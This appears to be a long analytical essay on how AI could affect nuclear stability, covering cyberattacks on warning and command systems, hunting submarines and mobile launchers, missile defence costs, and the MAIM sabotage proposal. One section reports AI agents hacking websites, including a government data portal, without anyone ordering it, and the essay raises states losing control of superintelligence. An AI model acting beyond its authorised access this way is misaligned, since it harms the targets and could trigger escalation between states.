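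Defenders also learn from each other's experience. Less than three months after the Ukrainian blackout, E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) gave other operators lessons and protective measures. AI systems could spread such lessons much faster.

But automation could remove the protection that mattered most in Ukraine, engineers' ability to operate the substations by hand. Lohn warns that companies may stop building manual controls into equipment run by AI, and that staff may forget how to use those that remain. Attackers can also deceive AI defenders, perhaps tricking one into disconnecting the systems it was supposed to protect. Whether AI makes infrastructure safer will depend partly on whether operators keep and practise manual methods.

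### Agents that act without orders

Lohn expects that giving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) more freedom to act on their own could increase the risk of accidental escalation. This became more than a theoretical concern in 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes these incidents as agents out of control, not as attacks that a government had ordered.

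The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. The United States and China had already agreed, in September 2026, to set up a channel for AI incidents, but a message sent through it would help only if the other side believed it. Investigators took months to understand Triton, while a government in a crisis might have minutes or hours. It would know that an intruder in its network came from a rival's territory, but not whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. A state that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent, so its rival would have reason to doubt that explanation even when it was true.

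## Attacks on nuclear warning and command systems

States have considered attacks on each other's nuclear warning and command systems for decades. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Israel reportedly used a cyberattack to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility, and the United States may have tampered with data in North Korean missile systems. But there is no public record of anyone shutting down a nuclear-armed state's command system. Judging whether AI could help someone do so requires understanding how these systems work and what protects each part.

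### Warning sensors

An attacker that blinded a rival's satellites and radars could hope to destroy missiles in their silos before anyone ordered them to fire. Delaying the warning could have much the same effect. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) notes that some submarine-launched missiles would give only a few minutes' warning. An attacker could also falsify readings to hide a real attack or simulate one, though few states would gain by simulating one, because the target might launch in response. Doubt may be the easiest effect to create, since operators who know that someone has tampered with one sensor have less reason to trust the others, including those that still work.

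The main protection against a faked missile launch is dual phenomenology, the American two-sensor rule. An attacker would have to deceive infrared satellites and ground radars at the same time, with matching signals. Hays traces the current guidance to two false alarms that put American nuclear forces on higher alert. In 1979 a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack ran on the live warning system, and in 1980 a computer chip failed.

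The rule gives less protection against blinding. If an attacker disabled only the radars, the satellites would still report a launch, but nothing would confirm it. Fewer sensors also cover some directions. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and analysts worry about missiles that approach from the south.

Warning satellites are also vulnerable to attack. General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the main ones "big, fat, juicy targets". The United States is now adding many smaller satellites in several orbits, and an attacker would find it harder to destroy them all. But the older satellites went through a strict certification for nuclear use, and the new networks may not. As Hays points out, officers will have to decide how much weight to give the new satellites' data. The new satellites could therefore make a total loss of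 warning less likely but leave officers less sure of the warnings they receive.

### Assessment and decision

American officers assess a warning in a series of conference calls. In the early calls, they judge the sensor data. A missile attack conference then brings in the president and senior commanders, and a final call is used to oversee the sending of orders. The 1979 false alarm led to a threat assessment conference but not a missile attack conference.

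An attacker could cause delays that use up the time leaders have to decide, or cut them off from their advisers altogether. It could also leave the missile warning intact but corrupt the other information leaders rely on, such as reports from the state's own bases or intelligence on the rival's intentions. Lindsay says the possible results include confusion, exaggerated threats and blame placed on the wrong country. He suggests mostly human protections: several advisers, several sources of intelligence, and a hotline to the rival.

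Buried and airborne command posts protect against physical attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that better AI would do little against these bunkers because finding them is not the difficulty. He thought AI might help more in tracking mobile command posts and aiming at airborne ones.

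If the American ground posts fail, a senior officer with a staff of about 20 can direct nuclear operations from an aircraft under classified procedures. But these aircraft need airfields, refuelling and safe airspace. Hays also notes that many important ground sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one attack could affect several of them.

### Orders to the forces

Blocking the launch order would disable every weapon that depends on it, so the link that carries the order is the most valuable one to break. Delaying the order could be enough if it reached the silos after the enemy's warheads did. A forged order could start a war or send a weapon to the wrong place. An attack that cast doubt on the order would leave crews with a message they could not verify.

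The United States sends each order by several routes at once. Relay aircraft trail long antennas and transmit at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater, so submarines do not have to surface to receive the order. Aircraft crews can also launch land-based missiles directly if the launch centres on the ground fail. Crews guard against forgery by checking each order against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must agree that it is genuine. Most American weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code.

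Much of the American system also uses older analogue technology, which is less exposed to modern cyberattacks, though Hays warns that the connections between old and new equipment create risks. Keeping command networks off the public internet removes the easiest way in, but spare parts, software updates and maintenance staff still have to reach the equipment, and Lindsay includes supply chains and technical personnel among the possible points of attack.

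### Why shared flaws matter more than weak routes

Backup routes protect a command system only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose three routes can carry a launch order and an attacker could defeat them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If the routes fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.12.

The attacker may also have found a flaw common to all three routes, perhaps in software they share, that makes them all fail. If the chance of this is 0.2, and the earlier 0.12 applies otherwise, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.30. That is about two and a half times the risk without the shared flaw. The table compares some ways of reducing this risk.

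| Change to the system | Chance that every route fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Halve the attacker's chance against the strongest route, from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Add a fourth route (0.5) that has the same flaw | 0.25 |
| Halve the chance of the shared flaw, from 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Add a fourth route (0.5) that does not have the flaw | 0.15 |

No number of extra routes with the same flaw can bring the risk below 0.2. Adding a mediocre route that works differently lowers the risk far more, which is a reason to keep an old radio network running even if it is slow and an attacker could often jam it.

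Lindsay recommends both backups and variety, but notes that varied systems are harder to fit together and that backups cost money and give operators more to process. Variety is also hard to verify. Two networks from different manufacturers may contain the same component, or depend on the same power supply or small group of technicians, so a defender may believe it has the 0.12 system when it has the 0.30 one.

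### What an attacker would have to achieve

Even in the worse case above, the order gets through 70% of the time. An attacker would need much better odds, and Lindsay thinks most states could not do the work needed to get them. The attacker would have to study the rival's network for a long time, rehearse the attack, and predict how the rival's officers would behave once their equipment started to fail. It would also need reports from inside the network to know whether the attack was still working, and each report would give the defender a chance to detect the intrusion.

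Testing such an attack would also be difficult. Stuxnet's developers had a working copy of the centrifuge system to practise on. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could not try out its malware on a real nuclear command network, because the attempt might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to build a model, whose accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a very secret system. AI could probably speed up building this model, but it could not supply facts about the network that the attacker's spies had failed to collect.

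An attack that worked in peacetime might also stop working in a war, because equipment gets damaged and the defender switches to reserve methods the attacker has never seen. Lindsay calls the period before this happens the "cyber effectiveness window". This window adds to the "use it or lose it" pressure on an attacker early in a crisis, when the two governments could still settle it.

An attack that is discovered could make a crisis worse even if it fails. The intruder may only want to learn whether the rival's deterrent works, which Lindsay thinks would usually be good for stability. But the rival cannot easily tell spying from sabotage, as with Volt Typhoon, and in a crisis it might conclude that a nuclear strike was close and fire first.

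Lindsay does not think this outcome is likely. A state that has found the intruder and restored its network can retaliate again, so it has a good reason to keep negotiating. A state that realises its network is badly compromised might back down. He lists 21 ways cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation, rates only four as plausible, and considers nuclear war by any of them very unlikely. He worries most about an intrusion that stays secret, because the attacker would then enter a crisis expecting to win while its rival saw no reason to give way.

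The danger also depends on which two states are involved. Lindsay expects only nuclear powers to attempt such an operation, because the attacker would want its own nuclear forces to fall back on if the operation failed. He sees the greatest risk where a state with strong cyber forces faces one with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences, as when the United States faces North Korea. He rates the risk for the United States, Russia and China as moderate.

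### When delay or doubt is enough

These obstacles are most severe for an attacker that wants to disable a command system completely. A more limited attack might still be useful as part of a larger one. Winter-Levy doubts that AI will break nuclear deterrence, but he told 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack could give an attacker more time to find submarines and mobile launchers. He considered cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks, and also the hardest to assess.

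Suppose enemy missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and the defender needs 20 minutes to detect them, confirm the warning, decide and launch, which leaves ten minutes to spare. A cyberattack that slowed the defender by 12 minutes would leave its missiles in their silos when the warheads landed, even if every network recovered within the hour. The same delay would make little difference to a submarine at sea, which can fire hours or days later. Delay is therefore most dangerous for a state that relies on launch on warning, which may respond by shortening its checks so that it can launch sooner.

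AI could also weaken a government's confidence in its command systems without attacking them. If AI systems kept finding serious flaws in software that experts had thought secure, officials would have to wonder what a rival had found in theirs. In the example with three routes, suppose they raised their estimate of a shared flaw from 0.2 to 0.4. Their estimated chance of losing every route would rise from about 0.30 to 0.47, even though the network had not changed. Leaders who feared that an attack could block their orders might then give commanders advance authority to fire.

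Defenders can use the same tools on their own systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command system, though it gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis. How much this helps depends on who is ahead in AI. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation on which deterrence rests.

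Uncertainty about hidden flaws should make an attacker cautious, because it needs to be almost sure that its methods will work before it strikes first. But the same uncertainty can frighten a defender, which has to worry about the worst case. AI might therefore make crises more dangerous without making a deliberate disarming strike more attractive, because the threatened state would be quicker to fire.

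### Entanglement and early-warning satellites

An attacker may damage a nuclear command system without meaning to threaten nuclear forces. Acton (2018), a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, studied how this could happen through entanglement, the overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear missions and weapons. A nuclear command system can be entangled because it also serves conventional operations, because non-nuclear weapons can damage it, or both (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). The systems at risk include satellites, ground radars, radio transmitters and communication aircraft. Many are in space or far from any likely battlefield, so analysts have often overlooked them.

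Early-warning satellites detect missiles whatever kind of warhead they carry, so the same satellite that would warn of a nuclear attack can also help defend against conventional missiles. If a state at war with the United States blinded one of these satellites with a laser to get its conventional missiles past American defences, the attacker would consider this an ordinary military operation, but American leaders would see a gap in their nuclear warning.

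Acton identifies three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation. The first is crisis instability in the usual sense, where American leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate. The second is "misinterpreted warning", where they mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. The third is the "damage-limitation window". Even if American leaders believed the attacker had only conventional aims, they might worry that further losses would leave them unable to limit the damage of a later nuclear war, for instance by striking the enemy's nuclear forces. They would have a reason to act before they lost that option.

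The risk is greater when a state depends on only a few satellites. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States would rely on six satellites for warning and four for nuclear communications once it retired its older ones, with limited backup on the ground and in the air. The article also reported that Russia was developing lasers to use against the warning satellites. The newer networks of many small satellites should make the loss of any one less alarming. But the Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse* cautions that warning sensors may become more attractive targets if they can track new conventional weapons such as long-range hypersonic gliders.

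The United States could separate its nuclear and conventional systems, but the two overlap heavily. According to Hays, for example, the AEHF communication satellites meet the standards for nuclear use but mostly carry conventional traffic. An AI system that attacked a military communication network could easily reach nuclear links the attackers did not know about.

### The 2024 attacks on Russian radars

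Ukraine's war with Russia partly tested these ideas. In April 2024 drones twice targeted an over-the-horizon radar at Kovylkino, about 360 miles from the Ukrainian border. In May drones hit Armavir, in southern Russia, where two Voronezh-DM radars are part of Russia's warning network for nuclear missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of them. A few days later an attack on another warning radar, at Orsk, failed, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*.

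The probable motive fits Acton's account. RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024) reports a suggestion that Ukraine attacked Armavir because the radar could track ATACMS, the American-made conventional missiles Ukraine was firing at Russian forces. If so, Ukraine damaged a nuclear warning system to help its conventional missiles get through.

Russia had said in advance that it might treat such an attack as grounds for using nuclear weapons. A 2020 decree signed by President Putin, quoted in Newsweek's *Ukraine May Have Just Crossed Putin's Nuclear Red Line*, covers attacks that could disrupt "the response actions of nuclear forces". An unnamed American official worried that damage to the radars could harm strategic stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) took the Russian threat seriously but thought nuclear use unlikely, because it would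 be out of proportion to the attacks. It was more concerned that Russia might deliberately raise the risk of nuclear war if it expected further strikes, especially if it thought the United States had ordered them.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Neither government had commented on the Armavir attack when RFE/RL reported it. The exercises Russia was holding with its tactical nuclear forces at the time had begun before the attack, so they were not a response to it. Soon after the attack, the United States allowed Ukraine to use American weapons against some targets inside Russia.

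The Ukrainian drone strike on the Armavir radar shows that a state can lose part of its nuclear warning system without escalating, even when its published policy says that it might. But the conditions were unusually favourable to restraint. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not follow up with a nuclear first strike. Armavir watches the south-west, while the shortest path for American land-based missiles crosses the Arctic, and Russia has at least ten Voronezh radars, according to Ukrinform's *Satellite images show scale of destruction following strike on Russia's early warning*. The cause was also clear, because drones leave wreckage. Russian commanders would have had far more reason for alarm if several radars had stopped working at once, for no visible reason, during a confrontation with the United States.

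## Finding, destroying and intercepting nuclear forces

An attacker that could delay a rival's launch order but not block it would still have to destroy the rival's weapons and intercept any missiles that survived. Silos and bomber bases cannot move, and satellites have photographed them for decades. A state's ability to retaliate therefore depends heavily on weapons it can hide: missile submarines and, in Russia and China, large trucks that carry and fire missiles. AI could help an attacker find both and could also improve missile defence.

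### Searching for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, but usually shows only the direction of the noise, not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It can find a silent submarine, but the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can use the echo, so they can steer clear.

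Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a Chinese detector with a range of about 6 km. Satellite radar can sometimes pick up the wake of a submarine near the surface. Satellite lasers might detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud.

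AI would help mainly by combining data from these sources. A faint magnetic reading is weak evidence by itself, but stronger if sonar and radar also detect something in the same place. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours how machine learning might sift data from thousands of sensors while underwater drones patrolled and coordinated with satellites. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that swarms of drones could eventually follow submarines on patrol. But drones have difficulty sending data from deep water, and one that surfaces to transmit may reveal its position.

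Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why more computing power would not be enough to find and track submarines reliably. Detection software may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. More sensitive software finds more submarines but also raises more false alarms. For illustration, software that made a million decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms an hour, in a sea that might hold two or three submarines. Tracking software can then join several false alarms into what looks like a submarine's path. Above a certain density of false alarms, the tracking software can lose real targets even with unlimited computing power.

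A submarine may also move into water that the hunter has already searched. If the hunter needs ten days to sweep an area once, then in the simplest model of random search its chance of finding the submarine within t days is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is 63% within 10 days, 95% within 30 and 99% within 46, and it never reaches 100%.

The submarine's owner can cheaply make the search harder. Winter-Levy mentions playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and Clark, in *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, proposes putting noisemakers on small drones. Climate change may also be making submarines harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

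Some Chinese articles claim that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, replied that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the target's signature. Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually.

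### Submarines in defended waters

American missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in defended waters near home, known as bastions, so an attacker knows roughly where to look but has to put its own forces at risk to search there. Clark and Walton describe networks of sensors in these waters, backed by mines and by aircraft and ships that can attack whatever the sensors find.

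The defender searches for the hunter while the hunter searches for the missile submarine. If the defender's sensors find the hunter at three times the rate that the hunter finds the submarine, the defender has a 75% chance of succeeding first. It can improve those odds by adding sensors, which are easier to install and maintain close to home. Even if the hunter succeeds first, the missile submarine can expose it by leading it past friendly sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

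Stefanick concludes that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and that they should remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if both sides improve together, but argues that a large lead in AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

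Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten the United States. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones there and sent aircraft and attack submarines to follow up each approximate detection. In the 1980s, longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay near home. The United States responded by towing microphones behind ships and gathering intelligence, some of it from tapped undersea cables.

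Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled of Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green studied this period in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015). Summarising their work for 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them, which gave the United States a greater advantage than people commonly acknowledge. But he said this advantage was never enough to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

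A major power can therefore leave part of its deterrent exposed for years. Winter-Levy accepts that this could happen again, but the conditions that allowed it are less likely to return. Submarines are now so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them in a crisis.

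### Searching for mobile launchers

Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see than submarines, but they operate deep inside a rival's territory. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. States also show their launchers in parades, and pictures of them can be used to train software to recognise them. AI could use this data to narrow down where a launcher might be, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the area.

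How much instant analysis helps an attacker depends on how far the launcher can drive before the warheads land. Suppose the launcher is a truck moving at 40 km/h, and the attacker's latest sighting of it is five minutes old when the attacker fires. The table shows the area the truck could have reached if it could drive in any direction, and how much the attacker would gain from instant analysis.

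| Missile flight time | Area with a five-minute-old sighting | Area with an instant sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,710 km² | 1,257 km² |
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 140 km² |

Faster image analysis reduces the area by about a quarter for the slow missile and by more than half for the fast one. Most of the delay is the missile's flight time, which image analysis cannot shorten. An attacker would do much better if it could keep watching the truck and redirect the missile in flight.

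MacDonald (2021) simulated the use of radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, to track mobile launchers for a nuclear attack on them. He found that the system would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. He thought it unlikely to put mobile missiles at serious risk. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) found that simple measures might prevent continuous tracking of China's DF-31 launchers, but that the launchers might still not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large.

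A state can hide mobile missile launchers from satellites by hanging metal netting over roads to block radar, with opaque fabric on top to block cameras. Crews can also drive through mountain valleys, where side-looking radar satellites have blind spots, or move only when no satellite is overhead. If a state with 100 launchers added 400 convincing decoys, an attacker would have to destroy all 500 vehicles to be sure of hitting the real ones. In a war, the defender could jam the satellites or shoot them down. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that false data can fool image-recognition systems, either in use or during training.

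FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues instead that technology is making the United States and others better able to attack these weapons. The cost of satellites may also be less of an obstacle than it was. According to Pimpale, a state could already build a network that tracked trucks continuously across a whole country, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028. He agrees that netting and decoys would work and that a defender could have them in place within months, but the defender would first have to know that it needed them.

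Russia and China keep their launchers in known garrisons in peacetime and disperse them in a crisis. Many of their submarines are in port at any given time. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. A rival considering an attack therefore has a reason to strike before the launchers disperse.

### The chance of destroying everything

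Destroying most of an arsenal may not be enough, because the few weapons that survive can still destroy cities. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the state also has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. The chance of destroying both forces completely is then about 22%, before counting any silos or bombers.

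An attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying all 100. Small arsenals offer much less protection. If the state had only ten launchers, a success rate of 99% against each would give the attacker the same chance of destroying them all.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Submarines of the same design make similar sounds, so a method that finds one will probably find the others, and a decoy that works against the software once may work every time. The next table keeps the average success rates the same but varies how correlated the errors are. The middle row assumes a small chance (4% for submarines, 0.8% for launchers) that an unknown countermeasure hides the whole force.

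| Errors | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers | Chance of destroying none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.60 | 0.37 | Almost zero |
| Partly shared | 0.86 | 0.81 | 4% for submarines, 0.8% for launchers |
| Entirely shared | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% for submarines, 1% for launchers |

Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely, which weakens the usual argument that large numbers protect an arsenal. They also make complete failure possible, which would leave the attacker facing retaliation from an intact force. This makes variety as valuable for weapons as for communication routes, because a method that finds submarines will not necessarily find truck-mounted missiles.

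The attacker also must trust its estimated success rate. If the real rate for each submarine were 80% instead of 95%, and the errors were independent, the chance of destroying all ten would fall from 60% to 11%. The attacker could not check the rate by testing its plan against the real force. Lalwani asked what a president would do if advisers said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even a president who believed them might not be certain enough to attack.

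Silos are easier to target because their positions are known, although their missiles can launch fastest. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better accuracy and remote sensing are making arsenals more vulnerable, and that states should keep several kinds of weapon in case a rival makes a breakthrough. They also warn that arms reductions leave an attacker with fewer targets to destroy. In the example above, cutting 100 launchers to 50 would raise the chance of destroying them all from 0.37 to 0.61. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from such an attack from millions to perhaps tens of thousands. He thinks this could weaken the nuclear taboo.

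### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete first strike. An interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the defence has less than 30 minutes to work. AI could predict warheads' paths more accurately, speed up decisions and help design lighter interceptors. It might also learn to tell warheads from decoys, one of the hardest parts of the problem. But it would need reliable data on a rival's decoys, and the rival could hide its decoys or make its missile tests misleading.

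The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each warhead and their errors were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one. The interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of having stopped all 11. A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. A much larger defence with a 99% chance of stopping each warhead would have a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads.

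Mobile launchers would be easier to defend against than submarines in one respect, because each carries a single missile and a surviving launcher cannot overwhelm nearby interceptors by firing many at once. This is one reason for interest in space-based interceptors, which could hit a missile soon after launch. Golden Dome, the American missile shield announced in 2025, would include them. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a small share would be near the launch site when needed.

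Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a space-based defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and its owner would have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit. They also think Russia and China could easily defeat it with countermeasures.

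Winter-Levy cited work by the physicist Laura Grego on this competition between attack and defence, and thought the attacker had the advantage. An attacker can fire from an unexpected direction, use manoeuvring weapons, send many decoys or attack the defences themselves. It could also avoid missile defences altogether with a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that could supposedly travel thousands of miles.

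### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defending state must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends, so the rival can always afford to build more. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defending state would spend only 10 cents for every $1 its rival spends.

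Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. The two sides would then spend equal amounts only if one interceptor were enough for each missile. If it took four, the defending state would spend $4 for every $1 the attacker spent. If the attacker also used $50,000 decoys, and each drew away one interceptor, even a $100,000 interceptor would cost twice as much as the decoy it hit.

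Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious given Pimpale's evidence, which comes partly from the accounts of two American space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 31–51% of their total outlay on making and delivering what they sold, and the rest on research and administration. If AI eliminated all research and administration costs but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three.

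Pimpale argues that production costs would fall too, because they include engineers' salaries and the price of components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, because much of its price reflects research and testing. The tenfold saving therefore depends on AI lowering costs throughout the supply chain. Pimpale is unsure how much AI could help with large-scale production, since workers often never write down the skills it requires.

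If the saving were achieved, a space-based defence that costs hundreds of billions of dollars today would cost tens of billions, which a superpower could afford. But lower costs would not by themselves solve the problem of decoys or help an attacker find a silent submarine.

### Whether the threatened state could adapt in time

Pimpale's case therefore depends on one state moving faster than another can respond. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could build a network for tracking submarines in two to four years. He expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years, even with advanced AI. A defender that had to redesign its submarines would be too late, though it might respond in time if decoys, noise and new patrol routes were enough.

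Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to keep up because defenders have so much at stake and many of their options need no advanced technology. They told 80,000 Hours that this could change if AI went from below human ability to far beyond it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy thought that even then, an attacker's armed forces would need time to test new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse. But he did not rule out a dangerous period in which one side had improved its capabilities and the other had not yet adapted.

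A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites or a vast network of underwater sensors, but it might not notice software that extracted more information from data a state already had. Such software could threaten mobile launchers sooner than quiet submarines in the deep ocean, because satellites already photograph roads but existing sensors provide little information about those submarines.

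Winter-Levy and Pimpale also differ over how much success an attacker would need. Many academic writers think destroying 90% of a large arsenal would be pointless, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American governments have long planned to limit the damage of a nuclear war, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says how much success is enough is a political question that technology cannot settle. Pimpale thinks a government might attack without knowing where every submarine was, if it trusted its missile defences to stop any surviving missiles.

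Under the threshold rule, a state might strike first on weaker suspicion if it expected retaliation to destroy two of its cities instead of 20.

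## Sabotage between rival AI programmes

A state that expected a rival's lead in AI to expose its nuclear forces could build decoys, but it could also try to stop the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will threaten to do this, and that the threat could help keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. In this context, monitoring capacity is a state's ability to see how far a rival's AI project has got, and response capacity is its ability to halt that project.

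### How MAIM would work

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. A state that built it carelessly might also lose control of it, which would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to see either outcome as a threat to their survival and to disable the project before it finishes. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to start the project.

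The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) as "fully autonomous AI research and development". Once AI systems design their own successors with little human help, a lead of a few months might grow into one that rivals could not close. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the original paper also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities.

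A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it found a dangerous one, it might secretly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop and show that the attacker was willing to go further.

To keep sabotage from turning into war, governments would discuss in advance which projects they considered intolerable. They would put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed. They would also work towards inspections that could distinguish dangerous projects from commercial services.

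Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can work only if each state can observe the other's progress and seriously damage its project, and expects to keep both abilities as AI improves.

### Watching a rival's progress

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. He notes that its proponents rely heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms can matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, and senior American officials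 admitted they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts, at any of a dozen or more laboratories with several sites each. Even successful spying creates tension, because an agent who can report on a rival's methods can also steal them.

False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5% chance of starting a recursion in any year, and that spies would detect 90% of real recursions but also report one in 10% of the years without any. The chance of a report in a given year would be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.14. Only about a third of reports would be true, so a state that attacked on every report would usually hit a project that was not a recursion. If inspections cut false reports to 1% of the years without a recursion, about 83% of reports would be true.

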